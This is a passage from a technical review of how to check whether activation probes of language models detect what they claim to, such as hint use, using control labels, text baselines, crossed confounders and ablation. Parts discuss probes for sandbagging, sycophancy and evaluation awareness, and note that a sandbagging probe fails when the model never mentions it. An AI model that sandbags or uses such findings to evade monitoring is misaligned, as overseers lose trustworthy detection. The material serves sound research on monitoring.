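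Hong and colleagues used a probe to train models to report hint use more accurately. A linear probe classified whether a wrong hint had influenced each response, and another language model classified whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B acknowledged the hint in 28.6% of the responses where the probe detected influence, and Gemma-2-9B did so in 23.1%. The researchers then rewarded responses for being correct and for agreement between the two classifications. With the best training method, the agreement score (macro-F1, where 1.0 is perfect) rose from 0.57–0.60 to 0.69–0.73 across three models. Accuracy on questions without hints fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

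In Qwen3-8B, the largest change was that the model stopped mentioning hints that the probe had classified as having no influence, so better agreement did not always mean more disclosure.

The paper is inconsistent about which token the probe uses. The main text gives the last token of the hint, but the appendix gives the answer letter, which fits the researchers' decision to exclude responses without one. The difference matters because activations at the answer letter can reveal which option the model chose. With hints that are always wrong, a probe could then do well just by detecting that the answer matches the hint.

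The probe's performance also depended on the model's reasoning mode. A probe trained on Qwen3-8B's short responses had a macro-F1 of 0.920 on new short responses but only 0.775 when the model reasoned at length first. Retraining on the longer responses raised the latter score to 0.894. A tester who changes the reasoning mode should at least retest the probe on new paired runs.

### How much activations add to the output

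A probe is useful only if it detects something the model's output doesn't already show. Evidence is mixed on a related question, whether a model's activations indicate that an answer is correct. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, averaged the difference between the activations for correct and incorrect answers over 50 questions. They chose the option whose activations lay furthest in that direction. On ARC-Challenge, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48% to 80%.

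Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the activations contain more information about correctness than the model's output uses. However, the 48% baseline came from ranking the options by the length-adjusted probability the model gave each answer's text. Showing the model all the options and asking it to pick one might have scored higher, so part of the gain could come from the choice of baseline.

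The gain also disappeared when a model wrote its own answers. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, using the direction to choose among five generated answers gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% when the model always chose its most likely next token. The researchers attribute this to the format of the generated answers, which were longer and more varied than the ones they used to find the direction.

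Two studies from late 2026 found small gains from using activations. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to output signals raised the AUROC for error detection by 0.002 to 0.004 on one task, where the output signals were already nearly perfect, and by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that a probe predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than simple features of the prompt, such as the question's category.

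However, *Revealing economic facts* (2025) fitted linear models to language models' activations using only a few dozen labelled examples. The linear models often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language models' written answers did, especially for less common statistics.

Hint use may also be easier to detect than correctness. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that a model must represent its own decisions, such as whether to refuse, but need not represent whether its answer is true. Following a hint is partly such a decision. But the label "motivated" also depends on what the model would have answered without the hint, which the model need not compute during the hinted run.

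Researchers can test whether the activations used by a particular probe add information beyond the output signals by training one classifier on the output signals alone and another on the same signals plus the activations, then comparing them on the same held-out questions. For hint use, the output signals should include the final probability of the hinted option, the entropy during the reasoning and the words of the reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin compared their probes only with GPT-5-nano and with other probes, so it is unclear how much of their probes' advantage would remain in this test.

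## Checking that the probe has not learned a shortcut of its own

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can pick up a shortcut just as the model can. It may learn a confounder, a property correlated with the label in its training data, instead of the label itself. In the benchmark by Ivanova and colleagues, for example, medical questions were correlated with hint use. Held-out data from the same source can't reveal a shortcut in either the probe or the model.

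Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a linear probe on the activations of Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inference to the best explanation). They represented each type with 250 questions from a different collection. The probe was 100% accurate on held-out questions, but it could have achieved this by recognising each collection's vocabulary or layout. When the researchers subtracted from the activations whatever a linear model could predict from the collection, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%.

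The test can't show that the probe detected only format. Each type of reasoning in this data corresponded to exactly one collection, so subtracting the differences between collections also removed the differences between types. Accuracy would therefore have fallen to chance even if the model did represent types of reasoning. Separating the two explanations requires new data in which type and collection don't coincide perfectly.

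The first two checks below need no new data, so they are the cheapest place to start.

### Control labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how easily a probe learns meaningless labels. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always be tagged as a verb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Because words recur, this memorisation also improves the probe's accuracy on held-out sentences.

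Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the control labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the control labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its extra 0.1 points on the real labels could easily come from memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real labels by only 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably help.

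To build a control task for hint use, a tester needs something that recurs in both the training and the test items. If each question stays on one side of the split, the question itself can't recur, but its subject can. In this invented example, the questions come from 40 exam subjects. The tester gives 20 subjects the label 1 and the other 20 the label 0 at random, and trains each probe once on the real labels and once on these:

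| Probe | Real labels (hint used or not) | One random label per subject | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 84% | 62% | 22 |
| Non-linear | 86% | 81% | 5 |

The non-linear probe is two points better at detecting hint use, but it can also score 81% just by recognising subjects and remembering a label for each. The linear probe is the safer choice. However, selectivity describes what a probe can do, so it doesn't prove that the non-linear probe relied on subjects when it learned the real labels.

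The more hint use varies between subjects, the more the subject alone can help the probe. If the model uses the hint on 70% of items in half of the subjects and 30% in the other half, a probe that relies only on the subject will be right 70% of the time. A tester can measure this effect by shuffling the real labels among items of the same subject, which preserves each subject's rate of hint use but breaks the link between labels and individual items. In this example, the linear probe's 84% accuracy would be 14 points higher than the accuracy possible from the subject alone.

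*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both kinds of control, but for position in the chain of thought rather than subject. Its probes predict whether copying an activation vector from the reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with vectors from early positions. In the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 probes had a higher AUROC on the real labels than on labels shuffled within each position. The average difference was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so the probes had learned more than position.

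Control accuracy can mislead when the model itself helps to learn the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that prompts the model to do the probing task instead of training a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, so it was the least selective in the comparison under Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion.

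The bigger limitation is that control labels can detect memorising but not confounders. Sahoo and colleagues' probe passed a test against shuffled labels (p < 0.0002), even though recognising the collection was enough to explain its score. *Excess Separability* (2026), which covers detecting whether a model saw a benchmark in training, therefore requires comparisons with both random labels and the best possible classifier built from surface differences between the groups.

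### Text baselines

The simplest baseline is a classifier that uses only the words. The tester keeps the probe's labels, data split and classifier type, but replaces the activations with word counts. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead counts strings of three to five characters, which also capture word endings and punctuation. The baseline should receive all the text that the model had processed by the probed token. For a probe at the end of the reasoning, that text is the prompt and the reasoning.

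Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, compared probes with three text baselines. The probes predicted three things about a user's request to an AI agent: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. A prediction counted as correct only if all three answers were right, so guessing would score 12.5%. On 920 ordinary requests, probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.02%, and a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, scored 83.26%. The vocabulary of the request was therefore enough to achieve most of the probes' accuracy.

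The researchers also wrote 220 deceptive requests, whose wording suggests a wrong answer to one of the three questions. One request states that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that answering requires live data, but the request already contains the answer.

| Classifier | Ordinary requests | Deceptive requests |
|---|---|---|
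| Probes on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02% | 60.45% |
| Bag of words | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Words and character strings | 85.98% | 35.91% |
| Sentence vectors from a separate model | 84.13% | 37.27% |

The probes' accuracy fell by a third, but their lead over the bag-of-words baseline doubled from 11 to 22 points. Probes on three other models scored between 58% and 62% on the deceptive requests. The activations therefore contain information about the requirements that these baselines can't get from the text, but misleading words also affect the probes' predictions.

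It is uncertain how much probes rely on the wording of a request. The probe was wrong on 33% of requests that disguised whether processing was needed, compared with 3% of ordinary requests. The wording of the disguised requests may have misled the probe, or those requests may simply have been harder. With only two possible answers, either cause would produce the same wrong answer. Telling them apart would require equally tricky requests whose wording suggests the right answer.

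### Removing telltale text

A text baseline can miss a cue that the probe uses, so the next check is to remove suspected cues and score the probe again. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 ICML paper, tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Some of the text the model processed revealed the behaviour, such as a system prompt asking for it or reasoning that mentioned it. When the researchers filtered out those tokens, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

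Filtering might also remove tokens where the activations carry a genuine signal of the behaviour. To avoid this, the researchers trained models to show bias or sandbag without ever mentioning it. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. The sandbagging probe did well in the ordinary evaluation but was no better than guessing when the model didn't mention sandbagging. The specially trained models may represent the behaviour differently from ordinary ones, but a monitor would have to handle that difference too.

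*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. Removing the most predictive words lowered their AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, which the paper takes as a sign that the probes relied on keywords. But a probe that has lost its information scores 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probe still separated the two groups well but ranked them in reverse, so something in the edited text must have pushed its scores in the wrong direction. A tester who gets such a score should examine the text that remains after editing.

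Deleting words can also make text unnatural. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which studies probes for moral judgement, lists three alternatives:

- keep every item with a certain word out of the training set, then test on those items
- test on paraphrases
- swap words so that the surface cue points to the wrong label

The paper relies on a stricter design. Both sentences in a pair contain the same morally loaded verb, and only the context makes one acceptable and the other not, so the probe can't use the verb to tell them apart. It still scored 0.85 on types of sentence it had not seen in training.

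### Training data that defeats the shortcut

If a check finds a shortcut, the tester can change the training data so that the shortcut no longer works. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues did this for models that process images in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026). They drew diagrams of five labelled nodes joined by arrows, and trained probes to answer questions such as "What colour is node A?" from the activations for a single patch (a small square) of the image.

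In pilot runs, the probes reached 100% accuracy on some patches. They had learned to output the colour of whatever was in the patch, whether or not it was node A. This gave the right answer every time on patches that showed node A. The researchers found similar shortcuts for all 11 properties they studied, including the shapes of nodes and the directions of arrows.

To fix this, they added an equal number of diagrams with no node A and gave these a dummy label meaning "not applicable". A probe that outputs "red" for every red patch is now wrong on those diagrams, so it also needs information about whether node A is present. After this change, the probes could still read node A's colour from patches near the node. But for arrows and other properties that involve two nodes, accuracy on the patches stayed close to chance throughout the image encoder.

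The same approach suits a probe that predicts which option a hint points to. If the hints are usually correct, the probe may instead learn to read which option the model ranks as most plausible. Adding prompts without a hint, labelled "no hint", penalises that shortcut, because the model still ranks one option highest in those prompts.

### Crossing the label with a suspected confounder

A more general design varies the label and the confounder independently. With two values each, this gives four groups of items. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built such a set to check probes that are meant to detect whether a model recognises a test. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user messages, which also differ in format. Devbunova added conversational test items and user messages rewritten as benchmark questions. The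 table shows how often each probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified the items as a test:

| Probe's training data | Test, benchmark format | Test, conversational | User message, conversational | User message, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third groups only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

This is a hint test with the probe as the classifier. The format is the hint, and the hint label is "test" for benchmark format and "user message" for conversational format. Weighted equally, the four groups form an independent test set, so the earlier formulas apply. The first probe's hint agreement is (98.8 + 100 + 100 + 94.5)/4 = 98.3%, its true accuracy is 51.1%, and its copying share is 2 × 0.983 − 1 = 0.97. The second probe's hint agreement is 51.4%, its true accuracy is 97.8%, and its copying share is 0.03.

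The second probe no longer follows format, but it may follow the collection each item came from. All the user messages, including the rewritten ones, came from one collection, and the conversational test items came from another, so a probe that recognised the collections would produce nearly the same numbers. Crossing removes only the confounders that the tester chooses to cross, and a test on a new collection would show whether others remain.

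When a tester overlooks a confounder, what the probe learns depends on whether the confounder or the intended property is easier to learn. In a 2026 experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, researchers compared 37 features of text in pairs to see which one a classifier would learn when both fit the training data. For example, they trained a classifier on Spanish code and English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code to see whether it had learned to detect the language or the code. They ran 663 pairs in both possible combinations, 1,326 comparisons in all, for both probes and fine-tuning, which changes the model's own weights.

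The results were regular enough to give each feature a strength, like a chess rating. The difference between two features' strengths predicts which one will be learned. For pairs left out of the calculation, this prediction was right 96.5% of the time for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuning. Language was among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest, so a probe for lying will tend to learn almost anything else that differs between the honest and dishonest examples.

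For probes, a feature's strength depends mostly on how far it shifts the average activations. Suppose that Spanish adds a vector **u** to some baseline and English subtracts it, while code adds **v** and prose subtracts it. The two training groups then lie at **u** + **v** and −(**u** + **v**) from the baseline, and a simple linear probe scores items along the direction **u** + **v**. Spanish prose lies at **u** − **v**, so its score is

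(**u** − **v**)·(**u** + **v**) = |**u**|² − |**v**|².

If **u** has length 3 and **v** has length 2, the score is 9 − 4 = 5, and the probe puts Spanish prose in the same class as Spanish code. The probe classifies by the feature that produces the larger shift, regardless of which feature the tester meant to detect.

This also explains why two remedies had little effect on probes. Naming the wanted feature in an instruction before the text usually moved fine-tuned models towards that feature, but it hardly changed the probes because it hardly changed the activations on the text. Exaggerating the losing feature, for example by making every sentence a blatant lie, reversed the result in only one of 663 probe contests.

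Adding examples that break the correlation worked better. The number of such examples mattered, not their share of the training data. But even when the researchers added one of the two missing groups in full, the classifiers handled the other correctly in only 69% of feature pairs. Most failures occurred when the wanted feature was a behaviour such as lying and the other feature was much stronger.

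The ranking for probes was almost the same in four other models with up to 32 billion parameters. But AI tools wrote much of the experiment's code, and the researchers did not review it in detail. They thought at least one of their conclusions was probably wrong, but were about 80% confident in the overall picture.

### Methods that need no labels

Since confounded labels cause so much trouble, it is tempting to do without labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe on pairs of prompts that end in opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". If the probe gives these the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, the training penalty for the pair is

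(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is true. The second discourages the probe from giving both answers a probability of one half. The hope was that few properties besides truth would satisfy both conditions.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can reach a penalty of zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. For example, a probe has zero penalty on every pair if it outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question contains the word "cat", and the reverse when it doesn't.

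They then tested such methods on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, by asking it about the sentiment of film reviews and adding "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. They scored the resulting classifiers against the true sentiment (true accuracy) and against the added word (hint agreement). True accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Two standard clustering methods mostly identified the added word, the most prominent feature of the activations, and so did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. The same thing happened when the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice.

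Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on less artificial data, using Llama 3.1 8B. In one experiment, the methods had to identify which of two solutions to a school maths problem was correct, and the researchers added a cue to one of them at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the cue was a character agreeing with the solution, less than 5 when it was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense. These losses are milder than the collapse that Farquhar and colleagues saw, and they depend on how prominent the cue is.

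Natural cues misled the methods more. When the question was whether a political statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The only exceptions were probes that combined many directions in the activations, and these didn't do reliably better on other data. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method but one tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. The methods that failed included a probe trained with labels on an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. So training a probe on a small set of clean labels from another task doesn't guarantee that it will avoid a prominent confounder.

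People would use these methods where they have no true labels, so nobody would notice such a failure. But measuring hint agreement doesn't require true labels. A tester can add a cue to the unlabelled data at random, train the probe again and count how often its answers match the cue. If there are two possible answers, a match rate well above one half shows that the method easily picks up cues of that kind instead of what it is meant to find.

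## Checking that the model uses what the probe reads

When a model often follows a planted hint, a probe can pass all the checks above and read the hint from the model's activations without having found what makes the model follow it. The rest of the model may get the hint from somewhere else or ignore it, as when Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes recovered a hinted option that the answer didn't follow. To show that the model uses what the probe reads, a tester has to change that information inside the model and see whether the answers change.

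### Information that the model doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on a task where verb tense was useless, then probed them for tense. The task was to identify implications and contradictions in sentence pairs from MNLI, and they kept only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a model choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on an equal number of ordinary pairs. They then used probes to classify new sentences as past or present tense, where guessing would be 50% accurate. The probes were 78% to 83% accurate on the models trained only on the past tense and 80% to 83% accurate on the others.

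Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, the probes were only 61% to 64% accurate, but again, varying tense in training made almost no difference. In a simpler experiment, a small network learned to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The inserted letter was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance.

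Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, went a step further by removing properties from BERT's activations and measuring how well it could still predict words. They fitted a linear probe, deleted the directions it used, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. These are some of the results for the last layer:

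| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Word accuracy before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
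| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe could read where phrases start, but deleting that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Deleting the part of speech lowered it by 32 points, compared with 4 for deleting random directions, so BERT uses the part of speech. The last row is harder to interpret because BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so deleting 738 directions leaves little information of any kind. Deleting random directions did almost as much harm.

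The result for phrases also depends on the task. In this table, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting the information about where phrases end lowered its score by 1.5 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by 0.4. A property that a model does not use in one setting may therefore matter slightly in another.

Across the six properties in the full experiment, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion, though six is too few to estimate a correlation well. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Decodability* why we shouldn't expect probe scores to rank properties by importance. Their probes on a speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these scores have no common scale. The researchers propose predicting the activations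 from the properties instead, which makes the properties' contributions comparable but still doesn't show that the model uses them.

The same mistake can make a model look better than it is. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network to tell land birds from water birds, using pictures where the background always matched the bird. On new pictures with all four combinations of bird and background, its accuracy on the worst combination was 38.4%. That rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but the background overrode this when it made predictions.

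That network was pretrained on a large photo collection, which may have taught it about birds, but the researchers found the same pattern in networks trained from scratch. Each image had a 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half, such as a 7 or 9. The two halves always agreed in training. On new images where they disagreed, the networks' accuracy on the bottom half was 0%, so they relied entirely on the top digit. Yet a logistic regression on the last layer's activations could identify the bottom half accurately when it was a digit or an item of clothing, though less well when it was a car or truck.

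A tester who relied on that probe would have concluded that the network did the intended task. A tester could also wrongly conclude from a probe that a model relies on a bias, because training a model not to rely on a bias can make the bias easier to read, as a later section describes.

### What a failed probe shows

According to Elazar and colleagues, a model can't use information that a probe reads no better than chance. Ravichander and colleagues claim only that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. A probe's failure would rule out use only if the probe could have read the information in any form and at every token. The linear probes in Goodfire's study, for example, missed most of what attention probes could read.

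Huang and Chang (2025) show in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* that activations can strongly affect the answer even where a probe does poorly. They trained a vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes in a picture. The model has a token for each small square of the picture and an extra one, the CLS token, which collects information from the others and produces the answer. To find out which tokens affected the answer, they used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another.

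For example, they ran the network on a picture of two shapes, A and B, and on the same picture without B. They then copied A's activation from the first run into the second. A looks the same in both pictures, so if the answer changes, A's token must contain something about the rest of the picture. In the middle layers, this copying changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, and copying in the opposite direction changed it from 2 to 1. But a probe on such tokens could not read the count accurately in those layers.

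In the final layers, the probe read the count from the shapes' tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations no longer changed the answer. For the CLS token, the probe reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but copying that token's activations affected the answer only in the final layers.

Part of this follows from the network's design, because nothing in the other tokens can affect the answer once attention has moved information to the CLS token for the last time. The results from the middle layers are more informative. The probe wasn't completely at chance there, and with more shapes the copied activations often moved the answer only part of the way to the right count. Each token may therefore contain a rough, partial count. Attention can combine many such tokens, while the probe read only one.

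### The ablation test

Ablation removes a part or direction of the activations to see how the output changes. For a linear probe with weights **w**, the direction is the unit vector **ŵ** = **w**/|**w**|, and ablation replaces each activation vector **h** with

**h′** = **h** − (**h**·**ŵ**)**ŵ**.

For example, if **ŵ** points along the first of two coordinates, (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). After this change, the original probe gives every item the same score.

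1. Fit the probe on one set of questions and set aside others for the test.
2. Run the model on the test questions with independent hints and again without hints. Calculate the hint agreement, the true accuracy and the accuracy without a hint.
3. Repeat these runs while ablating the probe's direction.
4. Fit a new probe to the ablated activations. If it can still read the hint, the ablation hasn't removed the information.
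5. Repeat step 3 with at least 20 random directions of equal size.
6. Compare the scores question by question, and estimate the margin of error by resampling whole questions.

Removing a random direction usually changes the activations much less than removing the probe's direction, because activations vary little along most directions. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) therefore also removes random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's, to within 20%.

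Rescaling all activations to the same spread before fitting the probe, a common preprocessing step, can also spoil the test. The tester then has to convert the probe's weights back by dividing each one by the original spread of its activation, and the resulting direction can be one along which the activations hardly vary. In one of Jiang's models, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, and ablating that direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%. But deleting all the readable directions removed almost all of the model's accuracy.

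*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives an example of a clear result. Ablating a fitted direction reduced an unwanted behaviour from 21 of 50 responses to 9, while ablating a random direction reduced it only to 19. The random ablation still changed the wording of 42 responses, so it affected the model but had little effect on this behaviour. In a second test, with the two halves of the data swapped, ablating the fitted direction reduced the count from 23 to 5, while ablating the random one left it at 23.

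### Three possible results

In this invented example, three models answer questions with two options, and the hints are independent of the correct answers. All three have the same scores before ablation, shown in the first row. With two options, the copying share is 2 × hint agreement − 1.

| What the tester removes | Hint agreement | True accuracy | Copying share | Accuracy of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
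| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 97% |
| One random direction | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 97% |
| Probe's direction, **information used** | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Probe's direction, **information unused** | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Probe's direction, **information stored in several places** | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 96% |
| Same model, all 15 readable directions | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 50% |
| Same model, 15 random directions | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 97% |

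If the model uses the information, ablation nearly stops the copying, and true accuracy rises because the model now works out the answers it used to copy. If the model doesn't use the information, it still copies the hint after ablation, even though the new probe can't read the hint. The model must be getting the hint from other tokens or layers, or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

When the information is stored in several places, the answers also stay the same, but the new probe reads the hint almost as well as the old one did because the tester has removed only one copy. Without the new probe, this model would look exactly like the one that doesn't use the information. To tell the two models apart, the tester has to delete all the readable directions.

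Jiang explains this with a vector that contains the same value twice, **h** = (y, y). A probe might use only the first copy. Ablating that copy gives (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly from the second. The ablation ruins the model's answers if the model reads the first copy, but doesn't affect them if it reads the second.

This was common in Jiang's experiments with small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After one ablation, a new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of 60 cases. Deleting all the readable directions removed 71% and 89% of two pretrained models' accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 3%.

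Jiang rightly concludes that even a large drop after a single ablation doesn't show that the model needs the information, since other copies remain. But if removing one copy changes the answers much more than removing random directions does, the model was using that copy, which is a weaker claim than that it needs the information.

Effects in real models are often smaller than in the table. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that makes models abandon a correct answer when the user objects to it. The direction they found in Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.778, and ablating it at every layer reduced such reversals by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3), about a quarter of the total. In Llama-3.1-8B, a direction with an AUROC of 0.710 had no detectable effect.

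As a negative control, they ablated a direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B that had failed their AUROC threshold of 0.70. Reversals fell by 2.1 points, and the interval ran from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 2.1. They count this as no effect, but the interval includes the 4.8-point fall found in the larger model. Three models are also too few to support their conclusion that a better probe score predicts a larger effect.

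### When ablation damages the model

Ablation can create activations that never occur in normal use, so the model's answers may change just because it is malfunctioning. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside their natural range.

Hint agreement alone can't rule this out. A model reduced to guessing between two options would agree with the hint half the time, about as often as the model in the table that stopped copying. But its true accuracy would fall to 0.50 instead of rising to 0.88. If a model has only stopped copying, its accuracy without a hint and its share of answers in a valid format should stay the same.

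Ablating random directions for comparison is a further safeguard. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), probes could read many features of Sudoku puzzles and mazes from a model's activations, but ablating the probes' directions had about the same effect as ablating random ones. Any loss of accuracy was therefore not evidence that the model used the probes' directions.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an intervention on completeness (C), or how fully it removes the target, and selectivity (S), or how well it preserves everything else. The combined score is 2CS/(C + S). Doing nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so it scores zero. An intervention with C = 0.9 and S = 0.5 scores 0.64.

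Elazar and colleagues' method removes the part of speech fairly completely, but deleting 264 directions probably removes other information too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeats their experiments with two more precise methods. Mean projection deletes only the directions that separate the average activations of the classes. LEACE is designed to make the smallest change that stops every linear probe from doing better than chance.

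Patching is an alternative to deletion. The tester copies the activation from a run whose hint points to B into a run whose hint points to A, and checks whether the answer changes to B. The copied values come from a real run, but their combination with the second run's other activations may still be unusual.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews two further problems. Patching part of an activation can change the answer through a normally inactive pathway, making unused information look used, though researchers disagree about how common this is. Later layers can also compensate for a change, making used information look unused.

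### Why steering isn't enough

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations instead of removing the direction. If steering leads to a behaviour, the direction is sufficient to cause it, but the model may normally produce that behaviour by other means.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a direction in Gemma-3-27B that could steer the model's choices between pairs of options. Yet removing it left 98% to 99% of the choices unchanged, even at the layer where steering worked best. Removing a random direction left only 75% to 96% unchanged. The paper's explanation is that many directions contribute to the choice, so the model can make the same choices without this one. As in the worked example, fitting a new probe and deleting all the readable directions would help test that explanation.

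### Which parts of a probe's direction matter

Even if ablating a direction changes the model's answers, the model may not use some of what the probe reads. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Decodability is Not Causality* with a direction that separates true from false statements. When they instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, the direction still distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

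The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features and ranked the features in two ways. One ranking measured how closely a feature's direction matched the probe's. The other measured how much a small change in the feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance alone would give less than one. They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed:

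| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing most to the probe's score, allowing for how active they are | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Closest match to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest effect on the answer in the second ranking | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features that best matched the probe's direction moved the probe's score more than three times as far as the features high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. A tester therefore can't identify the features that most affect the model's answers from a probe's weights alone. However, the set in the first row had the largest effect on both the probe and the answers. The researchers acknowledge that the mismatch comes from ignoring how active each feature is.

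Despite the paper's title, the direction does affect the model, since removing all of it changed 18.1% of answers. The random features are a weak comparison. Most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given token, so removing 16 at random changes almost nothing. A random direction of equal size would have been a stricter control.

When the researchers removed the features high in both rankings and tested the model on 800 statements, 86 answers also changed from "True" to "False", while only 4 changed from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the model did not become more honest. In a test for hint use, a bias like this, or a preference for one letter, could look like resistance to the hint, so the tester should also check accuracy against the correct answers.

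### A complete case: irrelevant details in physics problems

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, combined a behavioural test, a probe and an intervention. Their benchmark, DECOY, has 155 groups of four physics problems, and the problems in each group differ only in one irrelevant detail. In one group, the task is to calculate an object's kinetic energy from its mass and speed, and the irrelevant detail is the laboratory's floor area, which is 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres.

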